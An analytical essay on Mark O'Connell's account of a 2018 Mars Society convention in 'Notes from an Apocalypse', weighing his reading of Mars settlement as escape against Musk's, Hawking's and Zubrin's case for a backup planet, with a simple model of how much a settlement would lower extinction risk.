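# Mark O'Connell on the Mars Society, Elon Musk and space colonization as escape

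## The book and the Mars Society convention

*Notes from an Apocalypse*, published in April 2020, is a nonfiction book by the Irish writer Mark O'Connell. One chapter describes a convention of the Mars Society, an American group that campaigns for people to explore and settle Mars. O'Connell interprets the wish for a second inhabited planet as fundamentally a wish to escape this one. Elon Musk, who has done most to popularize the idea, argues instead that it would let humanity survive a catastrophe that destroyed the Earth.

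Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer, is the founder and president of the Mars Society. Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 with the long-term aim of settling Mars. He and other enthusiasts call Mars a "backup planet", a second inhabited world where humanity would survive if Earth were lost. Two philosophical terms are also relevant to the case for settlement. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists have reason to care about existential risks because extinction would rule out every later generation.

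### O'Connell's two books

O'Connell's first book, *To Be a Machine* (2017), is about transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities and human life with technology. The Washington Examiner's *Prep school* gives the book's full subtitle, which ends with "the Futurists Solving the Modest Problem of Death". O'Connell met people who freeze corpses in the hope of reviving them, and people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The book won the Wellcome Book Prize in 2018 and the Rooney Prize for Irish Literature in 2019. O'Connell said in The Paris Review's *How to Survive the End of the World* (2020) that if the book had a central idea, it was that extreme rationalism is "indistinguishable from outright madness".

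O'Connell's second book started from a private worry, which he described to the radio interviewer Terry Gross in Fresh Air's *Author Tours The 'End Of The World'* (2020). His son was watching a cartoon about a bear while O'Connell, on the same couch, watched a video of a starving polar bear looking for food in a trash can. He wanted to write about the tension between the two, and only later thought of using the apocalypse to give his anxiety a shape. Climate change was the main source of his fear, according to the Washington Examiner, which also identifies him as a socialist. Donald Trump's election in 2016 helped prompt his travels, and he finished his reporting in 2018, as he told the Los Angeles Times in *Apocalypse, you say?* (2020).

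He calls the journeys "a series of perverse pilgrimages", a phrase the critic Annalisa Quinn quotes in Michigan Public's *In 'Notes From An Apocalypse,' The End Of The World* (2020). In South Dakota he toured a former army munitions depot with more than 500 concrete bunkers. The developer Robert Vicino was selling them empty for about $35,000 each and promised a private army to patrol the perimeter. In New Zealand O'Connell went to see the lakeside land of Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. He spent 24 hours alone in the Scottish Highlands during a retreat with a group of pessimistic environmentalists, and he took a package tour of the abandoned zone around Chernobyl. At home he watched hours of videos by preppers, people who store goods and learn skills to survive societal collapse.

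LibraryAware lists eight chapters in the book. The Mars chapter is presumably the fifth, "Off-world colony", which follows one called "Bolt-hole". That order matches O'Connell's remark to Gross that Mars is "like the next step up from New Zealand". If the remotest comfortable country is the best refuge on Earth, the next refuge is another planet.

O'Connell's chapter probably records the strangest remarks of the weekend correctly, but a reader who wants a fair sample of the convention's programme has to go to the society's own notices. O'Connell told The Paris Review that he is "very unskilled as a reporter" and cannot steer a conversation. While reporting, he thinks less, writes down as much as he can, and looks for odd turns of phrase and incidents with symbolic force. He said that Musk and Thiel "function a bit like characters" for him and let him say what he wants to say about capitalism,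 though he added that he does not make things up. In his Irish Times review of *Notes from an Apocalypse*, John Self observes that O'Connell seldom challenges the people he meets, but lets them talk and adds his commentary afterwards. Self would have liked to hear them defend themselves. Quinn finds O'Connell more interested in how the apocalypse feels than in how it would work, and notes that his chapter on Chernobyl never explains what happened there.

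### The programme in Pasadena

The Mars Society, which Zubrin founded in 1998, is a modest organization. RealClearBooks' *Redshift* (2026), whose writer applied online to join one of the society's simulated missions, calls it "a scrappy nonprofit". Since 2002 the society has run the Mars Desert Research Station in southeastern Utah, a mock settlement that *Redshift* describes as "laboratory, theater, and summer camp all at once". The society's conventions are also small. According to the Mars Society (2015), about 250 people attended the 2015 convention in Washington, which had more than 80 presentations.

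O'Connell went to the Mars Society's twenty-first annual convention. In its announcement (2018), the society scheduled the convention for August 23 to 26, 2018, at the Pasadena Convention Center, which it recommended as close to both SpaceX and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Several reviewers place it, less exactly, in Los Angeles. The society named no theme in the announcement, and invited scientists, policymakers, entrepreneurs, journalists and space advocates to discuss whatever might affect plans for "the human exploration and settlement of the Red Planet".

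Much of what followed was ordinary aerospace. In June the Mars Society (2018) announced a plenary talk by Bob Balaram, chief engineer of the small helicopter that NASA was then preparing to send to Mars with its next rover. The society's *Honeybee Robotics VP to Discuss Martian Water Drilling* (2018) announced a talk by Kris Zacny, whose company builds drills for other planets. EdwardHeisler (2018), a member of the society's forum, reported in *Michael Meyer, NASA Lead Scientist for Mars Exploration, to Address MS* that the head scientist of NASA's Mars programme would speak too.

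HobbySpace's *The 21st Annual Mars Society Conference in Pasadena this weekend* reported that the flyer listed over 40 sessions, and highlighted a debate on NASA's plan for a crewed station in orbit around the Moon. NASA presented the station as a way to prove technology for later Mars missions, but Zubrin doubted that it would help anyone reach the Moon or Mars. He was more hopeful about Mars itself. HobbySpace's *The 21st Annual International Mars Society Conference* (2018) quotes him as saying that, on the technical side, "we are much closer today to sending humans to Mars" than the United States was to reaching the Moon in 1961, eight years before the first landing.

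The book's reviewers mentioned little of this engineering. They wrote instead about the chapter's discussion of who would settle Mars, how they would live and under what rules.

### What O'Connell saw and heard

Most of the convention audience was of retirement age, according to the critic Craig Brown, who reviewed the book. Outside's *'Notes from an Apocalypse' Is the Perfect Pandemic Read* describes the proponents of escape as "overwhelmingly white, male, and at least middle-aged", but this covers everyone in the book with an escape plan, including bunker buyers. UnHerd writes of "Elon Musk fanboys (they are usually boys)", which suggests a younger crowd than Brown's. All three descriptions are impressions rather than counts. The Mars Society does draw some young people, including a 13-year-old presenter whom The Planetary Society (2025) interviewed at the 2025 convention.

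O'Connell described Mars enthusiasts to Gross as "optimistic people" who say humanity needs a backup planet in case something goes catastrophically wrong on this one. An asteroid might strike, the climate might become unbearable, and in the very long run the sun will burn out. Some of them, including Musk, hope to see Mars in person, but the project's purpose is to preserve the species and is "not really about the individuals".

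In O'Connell's account to Gross, the enthusiasts were planning for a disaster that might come, as people do when they back up their files, and had not given up on the Earth. Other descriptions are harsher. Gross introduced the conference-goers as people who want a backup for "our doomed Earth", and Robert Jensen, writing for Resilience, described Mars as the planet to use "after we have trashed Earth". The difference matters when judging the enthusiasts' motives, and the interview is the better guide to what they told O'Connell.

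Panellists in Pasadena "earnestly discuss methods of founding a colony", according to The Rumpus' *The Privilege of Anxiety*, with Musk and Richard Branson, the founder of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, as their models. Kevin O'Kelly, reviewing *Notes from an Apocalypse* for the Harvard Review, writes that experts speculated about the opportunity to experiment with new kinds of society in a settlement, and about how children would develop physically in "gravity-free environments". That phrase is wrong for Mars, where surface gravity is about 38 percent of Earth's. The question is how growing up in that weaker gravity would affect bones, muscles and growth. The Washington Examiner is more accurate, referring to "a new gravity system" and intense radiation. It also reports O'Connell's objection that the children would have had no say in where they were born.

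Reviewers most readily quote a remark about freedom. Colin Asher gives the fullest wording in his review of *Notes from an Apocalypse* for the Washington Independent Review of Books. A speaker told the convention that when the first colonists land, they can announce, "We're here. We're free," and that no government or EPA (Environmental Protection Agency, the main US environmental regulator) will be around to forbid them to harm some endangered species. Brown quotes a shorter version that omits the EPA.

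According to The Rumpus, another speaker suggested that people who wanted to go to Mars but could not afford the trip might go as indentured servants in colonies run by Amazon and SpaceX. The reviewer stresses that the speaker was serious. Indentured servants work for a master for a fixed number of years to pay off the cost of their voyage, as many Europeans did to reach colonial America.

Both remarks are startling, and each came from a single speaker in a programme of more than 40 sessions. Neither Asher nor The Rumpus names the speaker or describes how the room responded. The remarks are good evidence that someone could say such things from the platform in Pasadena, but we can infer little from them about what the society or most of its members believed. At least one other planned talk approached the subject of living things differently. *Speaking in August at the 20th Mars Society Conference*,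 a post whose dates are those of the twenty-first conference, announces its writer's talk on "Planetary Protection and Settlement". Planetary protection is the practice of keeping Earth's microbes from contaminating other worlds, and the talk was to look for ways settlement could still work if explorers found life. That speaker also wanted settlement to go ahead, but treated native life as a problem that settlers would have to solve.

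UnHerd's review lists "MarsCoin entrepreneurs", along with sellers of gated communities, among the people O'Connell observed turning the end of the world into a product. Marscoin is a cryptocurrency that its backers intend for a future Martian economy. The review leaves unclear where O'Connell came across these entrepreneurs. The convention is the most likely place, but that is a guess.

Reviewers also noticed the language of settlement. Publishers Weekly's review *Notes from an Apocalypse* (2019) says that Mars enthusiasts in the book "fondly invoke white settlers' colonization of the U.S." and that O'Connell's sympathies lie with more progressive doomsayers. The review is describing the enthusiasts in general and does not attribute this language to any speaker in Pasadena. The clearest example quoted by a reviewer comes from an earlier convention. Vol. 1 Brooklyn's *We Are Alive* (2020)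 quotes O'Connell's passage about a speech Musk gave to the society in 2012. "The United States is a distillation of the human spirit of exploration," Musk told the members. He added that almost everyone in the country had come from somewhere else, and that no group of people could be more interested in "exploring the frontier".

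## O'Connell's reading of Mars as escape

O'Connell treats this talk of the frontier as a clue to what Mars enthusiasts want. In his interpretation, the escape reading, they wish to be free of Earth, its politics and their obligations to others. The reading contains four claims:

- Mars is an exit from other people.
- The society that enthusiasts imagine there is the United States founded over again, without taxes or regulators.
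- Their optimism hides despair about the Earth.
- The children of settlers would suffer bodily harm that they never chose.

The claims rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### An exit from other people

According to a review in The Rumpus, O'Connell came to see Mars as an "exit" that lets wealthy people imagine leaving everyone else behind and building a perfected community that only a few could enter. The reviewer quotes his phrase "a dream of dissolving all entanglements with, and obligations toward, other people", but applies it to all the escape plans in the book, so O'Connell may have written it about bunkers. O'Connell suggests that the dream has already come true in gated communities, gentrified neighbourhoods and shopping districts that most people cannot afford.

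Mars is the most extreme in a series of retreats that begins with the gated community. The next is the bunker complex in South Dakota, which O'Connell described on Fresh Air as the "logical conclusion of the psychology of the gated community". New Zealand comes after the bunkers, with its clean air, fresh water, stable politics and great distance from everywhere else. Thiel's interest in the country was partly influenced by *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicts very rich people will outgrow democratic states and stop paying taxes to them. J. Oliver Conroy, who reviewed O'Connell's book for the Washington Examiner, calls Mars "the ultimate bug-out site", using the preppers' term for a place to flee to.

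Each step takes the person escaping further from other people and from government. A bunker owner in South Dakota still lives under American law, and a billionaire with an estate in New Zealand has only exchanged one government for another, but a settler on Mars would have left every existing society behind.

A bunker and a Mars settlement also have different purposes, which weakens the comparison. A bunker is meant to save the person who bought it. When Gross pointed out that most people now in the Mars movement would presumably die before a settlement could serve as a backup, O'Connell answered that the project is meant to preserve the species. A supporter who expects to die on Earth sheds no obligation to anyone by supporting it. The comparison therefore fits people who plan to leave much better than it fits the movement as a whole.

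O'Connell also thinks that refuges of this kind rest on an illusion. He had already written his New Zealand chapter when a gunman killed more than 50 people in Christchurch in 2019, and he went back to revise it. The attack showed that the country was connected to the same forces as everywhere else. He came to value the country's response, above all the videos of Māori men performing the haka in grief and solidarity.

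O'Connell found more support for this view in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when he saw communities around him in Dublin grow stronger. Many preppers assume instead that people will turn savage after a disaster. His observation is a fair reply to someone who buys a bunker for fear of looters, but it has little bearing on an asteroid strike, which would be just as deadly however well people behaved.

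### A second America

Kevin O'Kelly, in the Harvard Review, credits O'Connell with noticing that wealthy proponents such as Musk want to live out an American myth by repeating the pioneer experience in space. Conroy reports the political side of the same idea, writing that Musk and Thiel see space as a "blank canvas" without laws, governments, taxes or poor people. He adds that their ideology and self-interest "look suspiciously complementary" in this respect.

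O'Connell explained the history behind this to Josh Gabert-Doyon of the British socialist magazine Tribune (2020). He had long been interested in Manifest Destiny, the belief that the United States was bound to spread across North America, and he connects it with an apocalyptic moment in European culture at the start of America's colonization. While reporting the book, he came to see stories about the end of the world and stories about colonial expansion as "mirror images of each other". Artists, writers and activists in New Zealand told him that billionaires buying land there were repeating the original conquest. O'Connell says that, "as far as we can tell", Thiel sees the country as a blank slate, much as the first colonists did when they treated it as terra nullius, land belonging to nobody.

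O'Connell told Tribune that it was "kind of bizarre" for enthusiasts to speak of colonising Mars. He called colonisation "the wrong term entirely", because as far as anyone knows there are no people or other living creatures there to colonise. He admitted that many enthusiasts would say "settlement" instead, but said they still "explicitly link what they're doing to the settlement of America".

This concession matters more than O'Connell acknowledges. The worst wrong of colonial settlement was what settlers did to the people who already lived there, and nobody can repeat that on an empty planet. The Rumpus' reviewer writes that would-be colonists are "bound to replicate the travesties of past colonial ventures", but the review's only example is the proposal for indentured servants, a wrong that settlers would do to each other. The American comparison is useful for thinking about workers and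 regulators on Mars, but not about conquest, unless explorers find native life.

This claim has the best support of the four because O'Connell can point to direct statements. Musk compared Mars with America in a speech to the Mars Society, and a speaker in Pasadena looked forward to a planet without the EPA. However, O'Connell went looking for this kind of material. He told Gannon, in *Mark O'Connell's guide to surviving the apocalypse*, that he could have written about Irish or British preppers, but that the psychology of prepping seemed more closely tied to Americans' sense of themselves as a frontier nation. Choosing American subjects for that reason made him more likely to find frontier thinking.

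### Nostalgia and despair

O'Connell calls the futurists' outlook "future-nostalgia". According to Conroy, he hears echoes of the Cold War space race and European imperialism in it. Conroy says this apparent optimism is really cynical and fatalistic, and that the enthusiasts' zeal for space is an admission that they "have given up Earth for dead".

In *The man who looked the apocalypse in the face* (Dass, 2020), an interview a few months after the book came out, O'Connell explained the nostalgia but not the despair. Dass asked him about Mark Fisher, a British cultural critic who wrote that we are haunted by futures that failed to happen. O'Connell replied that Musk's Mars enterprise was "such an obvious exercise in nostalgia for a lost future". He said that people in the late twentieth century still talked about the future as a realm of possibility and progress, but that hardly anyone does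 now. He agreed with Fisher that much of the reason is a melancholy acceptance that capitalism is inescapable.

A person can be nostalgic in this way without despairing of the Earth. An engineer who grew up watching the Moon landings may want the programme to resume and still be cheerful about life on Earth. To show that this nostalgia implies despair, O'Connell would need evidence that enthusiasts expect the Earth to be lost soon or no longer care whether it is. No reviewer reports such evidence, and O'Connell himself called the enthusiasts optimistic on Fresh Air.

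O'Connell later partly conceded the point in a January 2025 column for The Irish Times, whose headline said Musk is "right about one thing". The summary below the headline described as an "uncomfortable fact" that Musk, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman of OpenAI are the people "invoking a positive vision of the future". This fits what he told Dass, since an old vision of the future will stand out when nobody offers a new one. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that the vision is really a form of despair.

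O'Connell also has a complaint about technological rescue that does not depend on anyone's despair. In February 2025 he wrote about proposals to cool the Earth with mirrors in space. According to the summary of that column, the more speculative technologies are "the opposite of a solution", because they encourage us to imagine future fixes instead of dealing with climate breakdown now. *The nerd elite of Silicon Valley has a plan* (O'Connell, 2026), published in November, is about a plan to save the world from climate change, which its summary calls "more of a 'Band-Aid'". Newspaper editors usually write headlines and summaries, so the wording may not be his. But this complaint is stronger than the one about despair, because sincere optimists can also divert attention from a problem.

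### Children who never chose Mars

The fourth claim is ethical and would stand even if O'Connell were wrong about everyone's motives. As Conroy reports the argument, children on Mars would have no say in living there, would suffer "crippling effects" from the weaker gravity, and probably would not have chosen such a life.

Lack of consent is not enough to support this argument, because no child agrees to be born. The harm must also be serious, and the parents must have had a better place to raise a family. They did, since they could have stayed on Earth. How serious the harm would be is uncertain, because nobody has ever grown up in Martian gravity. "Crippling" is therefore a prediction, though the lack of evidence is not a good reason to try it on children.

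O'Connell had faced a milder version of the same problem. He agonized over whether it was right to bring children onto a warming planet, and in the opening chapter he asks, "Is it not a terrible time to be having children". Annalisa Quinn writes in her NPR review that the question seemed ridiculous once his two children had arrived. Parents on Mars might well come to find it ridiculous too. O'Connell can answer that those parents would have left a safer planet, while he had no safer one to offer his children.

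This is also the most important claim for advocates of a backup planet to address. A settlement that depended on new arrivals from Earth would die out if Earth were lost, so preserving the species would require people to bear and raise children on Mars for generations. The plan would therefore expose those children to any harm that Mars does to a growing body.

### Motives, ideology or symbol

The other three claims could be about what enthusiasts privately want, about the ideas their movement shares, or about what Mars stands for in a book on capitalism. O'Connell moves between these without always saying which he means.

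The evidence about motives is thin, and O'Connell himself has some doubts. He told Tribune that he was never convinced that Thiel expected civilization to collapse. He said Thiel is an investor who spreads his bets, and with that much money it may simply make sense to own a safe retreat. O'Connell first published the New Zealand chapter as a long article in the Guardian, and the response startled him. Readers thought he was announcing the end of the world, when he had meant something "much more open-ended, and much more vague". He allowed that this "maybe speaks to my vagueness as a writer". He also told Dass that he saw no concrete evidence of bunkers in New Zealand and was as interested in the perception as in the reality. If O'Connell is this unsure about why Thiel wants land in New Zealand, we should be at least as careful about what a hall full of strangers wants from Mars.

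The evidence about ideology is better, because the enthusiasts speak in public about freedom, frontiers and new societies, and anyone can check whether those themes recur. O'Connell told Dass that "a deeply individualist understanding of the world" unified the people he had met, from preppers to billionaires. For preppers, he could point to their fear of other people, which he told Tribune was their real fear. Individualism describes the Mars Society less well. Some members think about government in individualist terms, but they want to found a community, and people living under a dome with a shared air supply would depend on each other more than people do in Dublin.

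Much of what O'Connell says about his method suggests that he is writing about symbols. He uses Musk and Thiel rather like characters, and told The Paris Review that they "occupy a symbolic position". Gross quoted him as writing that everything in the book exists as a metaphor for a psychological state, and he told Dass that bunkers are "constructed metaphors for underlying political and economic structures". He reads himself this way too, and wondered in Tribune whether his writing about his fears of collapse was also about his desires.

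O'Connell's reading of Mars as escape is most convincing as an interpretation of an ideology. Mars works well as a symbol of that ideology because it takes the gated community to its extreme, which makes ordinary gated communities look stranger. But the symbol doesn't explain why a particular retired engineer spent a weekend in Pasadena, and the reading goes wrong when O'Connell or his reviewers treat the symbol as a fact about what people want.

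Three of those reviewers help show where the reading is weak. Conroy is the most favourable of them on this subject. He finds the book unfair to preppers because O'Connell treats them all as right-wing survivalists and overlooks communal traditions such as the Mormons'. He also objects that O'Connell relies on *Doomsday Preppers*, a television show most preppers regard as a caricature. But he thinks O'Connell is "on stronger ground" with Silicon Valley and calls the investigation of space colonization "particularly compelling". That praise is a little generous. The scale from bunker to Mars depends on a sound account of bunker people, and O'Connell may have made the same mistake in Pasadena, letting the most striking believers stand for the rest.

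O'Kelly objects to the whole work, which he considers largely "a book-long exercise in avoidance". He says O'Connell promised to confront the end of the world but instead wrote about "subcultures of privileged obsessives" and disaster tourism. In the Mars chapter, confronting it would have meant asking how likely a catastrophe is and whether a second planet would help.

Quinn notices the same habit but likes it more. When O'Connell's therapist asked what he thought of Steven Pinker, the psychologist who argues that there has never been a better time to be alive, O'Connell wondered whether Pinker's hair was great or terrible and never considered the argument. Quinn calls this a "winning and unabashed" way out and takes it as a portrait of an anxious mind. The habit is funny, and fair in a book about anxiety, but it means that O'Connell reads Mars as escape without estimating the risks that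 Mars enthusiasts give as their reason for going.

Quinn also notes that O'Connell contrasts the bunker and the Mars habitat with a small house in Dublin full of people he loves. When O'Connell was absorbed in visions of doom, his wife reminded him that "this was a house, and people were trying to live in it". He told Gannon that he wanted to argue, "in a subtle, non-polemic way", that civilization will survive through community, and his reading of Mars as escape supports that argument by criticizing the alternative.

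### Musk in the later columns

O'Connell has since become a columnist for The Irish Times, where he is much less tentative. In *Elon Musk makes being a billionaire plutocrat look profoundly uncool* (2024), written after Musk jumped up and down behind Donald Trump at a rally, he calls Musk the focus of a "quasi-messianic cult" whose followers believe he will save humanity by settling Mars. He says he has met some of them and "they're not all insane". He flatly predicts, without giving a technical reason, that Musk will not build a settlement there, and he describes Earth as the planet Musk "is so desperate to leave".

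That last phrase is a plain claim about motive, and the best story in the column counts against it, because in it Musk does not seem to want to be free of other people. As a guest at the Super Bowl, he kept checking his phone because President Biden's post about the game was doing better than his own. He left early, flew to San Francisco and summoned dozens of employees on a Sunday night to discuss adjusting the algorithm.

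*Elon Musk's vision of pre-immigration Ireland* (O'Connell, 2025) also discusses Musk's nostalgia. In a conversation about immigration with the podcaster Joe Rogan, Musk had talked about hobbits and "the Shire", the rural idyll in Tolkien's novels. O'Connell complains that neither man took any interest in the housing crisis or the failures of the state that make migrants a convenient scapegoat. The column is about Ireland, not Mars, but it gives some support to The Rumpus' suggestion that people with escape plans fear difference most.

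In 2026 O'Connell wrote about Thiel again when Thiel's private discussion group, Dialog, met at an estate in Ireland, with Musk among those invited. According to the summary of *Peter Thiel's Irish gathering is not part of some secret plot* (O'Connell, 2026), Thiel's anti-democratic ideals "have been out in the open for years". This argument is better than the New Zealand chapter's because it relies on what Thiel has declared in public, whereas in that chapter O'Connell had to guess at the meaning of an empty sheep station.

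In September he turned to predictions that artificial intelligence will end humanity. The summary of *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) describes these ideas as feeding a "hype cycle" and serving the industry's desire for investment. He had treated Mars in much the same way, asking how predictions of doom benefit the people who make them. The question is worth asking, but a prediction that attracts investors can still be true.

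### The "biological bootloader"

O'Connell's harshest judgment of Musk is in an April 2025 Irish Times article, *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI*. It opens with a story from Jaron Lanier, an early developer of virtual reality. At a lunch in Palo Alto, some young AI scientists told Lanier that they would never have a "bio baby". They said that parents become committed to their human child, when it is more important to be committed to the AI of the future.

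O'Connell links this attitude to effective accelerationism, a movement whose members want to develop AI as fast as possible and without regulation. The more hopeful members expect superintelligence to cure diseases and make everyone rich. He traces a darker version, in which machines replace humans, to the English philosopher Nick Land.

He then quotes a post by Musk: "It increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence." A bootloader is the small piece of code that starts a computer's operating system. O'Connell concludes that for Musk humanity is important "only as a necessary facilitator of superintelligent AI", and counts Musk among people who hold humanity in contempt. He doubts that Musk has read Land, but thinks Land's ideas have reached him indirectly.

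The post does not support that conclusion. "It increasingly appears" introduces a forecast, and Musk does not say he welcomes what he foresees. Someone could make the same forecast in horror. O'Connell treats a claim about the part humans may play in history as a claim about what humans are worth. Musk had already used the image in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped humanity was not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence, and that unfortunately this was looking more probable.

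The 2025 version leaves out the hope and the regret, and by then Musk owned a company, xAI, that was building advanced AI. He may have become resigned to the outcome, or even come to like it, but we can't tell which from the post alone. If O'Connell is right that the post shows contempt, his reading of Mars also needs correcting. A man who did not care whether humanity survived would have no reason to want a backup of it, so Musk's purpose could not be the one O'Connell described on Fresh Air, preserving the species.

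## The case for Mars as insurance against extinction

Since at least 2012, Musk has given the survival of humanity as his reason for going to Mars. He makes the insurance argument, which holds that settling Mars is worth the cost because it lowers the chance of human extinction. The physicist Stephen Hawking made much the same argument, and it would need an answer even if O'Connell were right about everyone's motives.

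### Musk and Hawking

In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), Musk says people can either stay on Earth forever, where some event will eventually wipe them out, or spread to other planets. He says he has no "immediate doomsday prophecy", but his argument doesn't need one, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Hawking, quoted in New Humanist, said that the chance of a disaster in any given year may be quite low, but that "it adds up over time" until a disaster is nearly certain. If the chance were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding a disaster would be about 37 percent over 1,000 years (0.999 to the power of 1,000) and below 1 percent over 5,000 years.

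Hawking's deadlines were less careful, and they weaken the insurance argument. In late 2016 he gave humanity about 1,000 years on Earth, according to Fortune (2018), and half a year later he cut that to 100, citing climate change, epidemics, population growth and "overdue" asteroid strikes. But asteroids that arrive at random are never overdue, because a long gap does not make the next strike more likely. Also, not every disaster on his list would kill everyone.

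For Musk, only a self-sufficient settlement, one that could survive indefinitely if supplies from Earth stopped, would count as a backup. In a May 2025 talk at SpaceX's base in Texas, transcribed in *Starbase 2025 transkribacia video* (2025), he said the settlement could not lack anything, "even the equivalent of vitamin C". He guessed that it would need a million tons of cargo, or perhaps ten million. In the 2017 paper he had put the population at a million people, who would travel on 10,000 flights of 100 passengers over the 40 to 100 years after the first ship.

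In Fox News' *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk*, Musk said ships to Mars might stop because civilization on Earth had "died with a bang or a whimper". Life insurance is a good comparison because it pays out to someone other than the person who dies, just as a Mars colony would preserve life without saving the people on Earth.

Musk has never relied on the insurance argument alone. Stranger's Guide's *Colonizing Mars* quotes two reasons he gave in 2015 for settling Mars: a "defensive" one, to keep the light of consciousness from going out, and the "amazing adventure" of it. He is also less attached to Mars than he was. Fortune (2026) described Mars as his insurance policy in January 2026, but in February he announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* quotes him as saying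 that the company's mission "remains the same". In 2017 he had thought the Moon too small, airless and poor in resources to be a good second home. But the insurance argument requires only a second place where people could survive without Earth, which need not be Mars.

### Zubrin's frontier

Zubrin mainly wants Mars for what people would create there. Rand Simberg reviews his book *The New World on Mars* (2024) in *There Is a Planet B*, published in The New Atlantis. Zubrin expects Martians to be great inventors because they will be short of nearly everything. A shortage of workers would push them to build labour-saving machines, as it did in nineteenth-century America, and a lack of farmland would lead them to breed more productive crops. He thinks they would license their inventions to Earth and that ideas would be their most important export.

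Zubrin also expects Mars to produce liberty. He follows the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who believed that the open frontier had created American democracy. Zubrin hopes settlers on Mars could improve on the American founders' work in law, education and individual rights. O'Connell's claim that enthusiasts want to found America again therefore fits Zubrin well, though Zubrin probably wouldn't take it as a criticism. He replies to people who call this imperialism that the mistreatment of native peoples "was evil because the natives were people", and that Mars has only rocks. O'Connell made nearly the same point to Tribune.

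Zubrin's settlement would make a poor lifeboat. Simberg writes that Zubrin recognizes it would depend on Earth's advanced industry always, "or at least for a very long time", and it would fail Musk's test for as long as it did. It would also support itself by selling to Earth, so it would lose its customers if people on Earth died out. Simberg's long account of the book mentions no lifeboat argument. This doesn't show that Zubrin rejects the argument, and he may well welcome a backup as a bonus, but his case for settlement doesn't need one.

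An earlier essay in The New Atlantis draws the same contrast. Its writer says that Musk talks explicitly about disaster, while Zubrin offers "a sense of hope and destiny" and has called human exploration "the chance to do something heroic". The writer then argues that people who need Mars to restore their hope must have lost it, so "in some psychic sense" the disaster has already happened. This resembles O'Connell's claim about hidden despair, but the reasoning implies that anyone who hopes for anything is in despair.

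The enthusiasts O'Connell described on Fresh Air talked about a backup planet, so some Mars Society members share Musk's reason for colonizing Mars. But a member can hold Zubrin's view without holding Musk's, and refuting the insurance argument would not refute that member's reasons.

### Why the last survivors matter

The insurance argument depends on a claim about future generations, though it is usually stated as if its value were obvious. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic defence of that claim, retold in The New York Review of Books. He compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greatest moral difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1 percent would destroy the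 whole future of humanity.

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002), then a philosopher at Oxford, turned this idea into a rule for setting priorities. The rule, which he called "Maxipok," is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any that avoids existential disaster. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of such a disaster would deserve very serious attention, and he thought it misguided to put the chance below 25 percent.

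In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold about 10²³ humans at a time if it were colonized. He concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than colonizing space quickly. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he reckoned that cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying colonization by more than 10 million years. Someone who relies on Bostrom to argue for settling Mars therefore has to show that it would make humanity safer, not only that settling space would be good.

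Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, reached a similar view of extinction in *The Precipice* (2020), though he also appealed to what we owe past generations, who handed their work on to us.

A philosopher can reject all this by holding that it is morally neutral whether additional happy people come to exist. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a critique in the journal Radical Philosophy, lists rejecting this "intuition of neutrality" among longtermism's distinctive claims. Even on the neutral view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill eight billion people. But if an asteroid sterilized the Earth, those people would die even if a million others were living on Mars.

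The insurance argument therefore depends more heavily on the value of future generations than most other plans to reduce existential risk do. Deflecting an asteroid would save people alive now and their descendants, while a Mars colony would save only the settlers and future generations. Musk also says that Mars might "come to the rescue of Earth", but it could do so only if some people on Earth survived the disaster.

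### How much a settlement would help

Ord thinks space settlement would help but could not make humanity safe by itself, because some disasters would destroy a Mars settlement as well as Earth. If disasters struck each planet independently, he writes, a growing number of settlements could keep humanity going indefinitely. But war, disease and tyranny tend to spread. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post that disputes his conclusion, quotes him as saying that a few risks, including unaligned artificial general intelligence (a highly capable AI whose goals conflict with ours), are "almost completely correlated" across planets.

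Let *p* be the chance this century of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth. Let *s* be the chance that a self-sufficient Mars settlement exists by then, and *c* the proportion of such catastrophes that are shared risks. The settlement saves humanity only if the catastrophe happens, the settlement is ready and the danger stays on Earth, so it would reduce the risk of extinction by *p* × *s* × (1 − *c*). The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

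| Catastrophe on Earth (*p*) | Settlement ready (*s*) | Shared risks (*c*) | Fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 4.5 percentage points |

The largest gain comes from raising *s*, so the argument depends heavily on whether anyone can build such a settlement in time. Ord's estimates also make the bottom row look optimistic. He puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six and the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, so AI would account for 60 percent of the total. Earth and Mars would share nearly all of that AI risk. With *c* at 60 percent, the 4.5 points shrink to 2.

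Musk said in Texas that a civilization on two planets might last ten times as long as one on a single planet, or longer. Suppose that each planet has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone on it, and that no disaster affects both. A civilization on one planet would last 1,000 years on average. With two planets, the first disaster would come after about 500 years and the remaining planet would last about 1,000 more, for a total of 1,500. The civilization would last much longer only if the survivors resettled the empty planet before a disaster struck their own.

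Shared risks also limit how much longer humanity can last with a second planet, even if survivors on one can resettle the other. If half of all deadly disasters destroy both planets, humanity can last at most twice as long as it would on one. Musk's factor of ten requires that share, *c*, to be no more than 10 percent.

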